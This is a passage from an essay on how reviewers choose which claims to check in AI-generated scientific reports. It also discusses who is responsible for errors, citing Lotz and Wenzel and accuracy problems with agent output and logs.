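Checking every claim looks best if time doesn't matter, but the table assumes that the reviewer is as alert at the hundredth claim as at the first, which seems unlikely after 15 hours.

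A random sample of claims would probably miss the one claim that could invalidate the hypothesis. It is better for estimating the report's overall reliability, and it can expose recurring faults, such as numbers taken from the wrong run. But if a reviewer checks 20 random claims in a long report and finds nothing wrong, up to about 14% of the report's claims could still be unsupported, at 95% confidence.

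When reviewers are deciding whether to test a hypothesis, starting with the key claims is the best use of limited time, but choosing those claims is difficult. If the system supplies the list, it may leave out an assumption it never stated, and the reviewer would then check five well-supported claims and miss the sixth. Reviewers can guard against this by making their own list of what the hypothesis requires before they look at the system's list. For compound X, a pharmacologist would probably put "X reaches the tissue" near the top, although the report gives no source for that claim.

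For the remaining claims, the Kosmos figures suggest checking syntheses before statements about data. If those rates held elsewhere, about four in ten syntheses would be inaccurate, compared with one or two in ten statements about data. Reviewers also need the underlying files, because consulting them changed several verdicts in the human review of the XCIENTIST audit.

No published experiment seems to compare these ways of choosing which claims to check for machine-proposed hypotheses, so the argument for checking key claims rests on arithmetic like this. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could plant errors in several reports, give each reviewer equal time and a different way of choosing claims, and count how often the reviewers made the right decision about the hypothesis.

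### Who answers for an error

Lotz and Wenzel argue that legal and moral responsibility has to stay with people, because a computer system can't bear it. Making someone responsible also gives that person a reason to check. Under this view, a scientist who publishes the claim that X lowers Z is responsible for it, even if an agent wrote the sentence and another agent approved it.

They add that only people who are able to check can bear responsibility, which makes this harder to apply. A scientist who signs 100 claims after reading ten has accepted responsibility for 90 they haven't read. If one of the 90 is wrong, blaming the scientist is fair in one sense, since nobody forced them to publish it. But blame won't prevent the next error if the report is too long for anyone to check.

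Some errors are also impossible for a user to find. When a coding agent's software leaves the model's replies out of its log, as happened with SWE-agent, the saved record looks complete. The developer is much better placed than the user to discover and fix the omission. It seems reasonable to hold developers responsible for the accuracy of the record, and scientists responsible for the claims they choose to publish from it. Sometimes it will be hard to decide who is responsible, for example when a scientist relies on a citation checker that a developer advertises.

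A record of the review would make responsibility more specific. For each claim, it could list who checked it, the date, the version of the text and what material they opened. A later reader would learn much more from "Dr A read the methods section of the cell study and confirmed the dose" than from "approved by Dr A". The record would also show which claims nobody had checked, so the scientist could remove them, check them or state that they are unchecked.

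Lotz and Wenzel describe using an agent to search the literature for their article and supply summaries with exact quotes. They chose which works to cite from this material, then read every cited work themselves. In the process they found one-sided assessments and wrongly extracted author names. They also worry that scientists will lose the skills needed to check an agent's work, because someone who has never designed an analysis can't judge whether an agent has designed one well.
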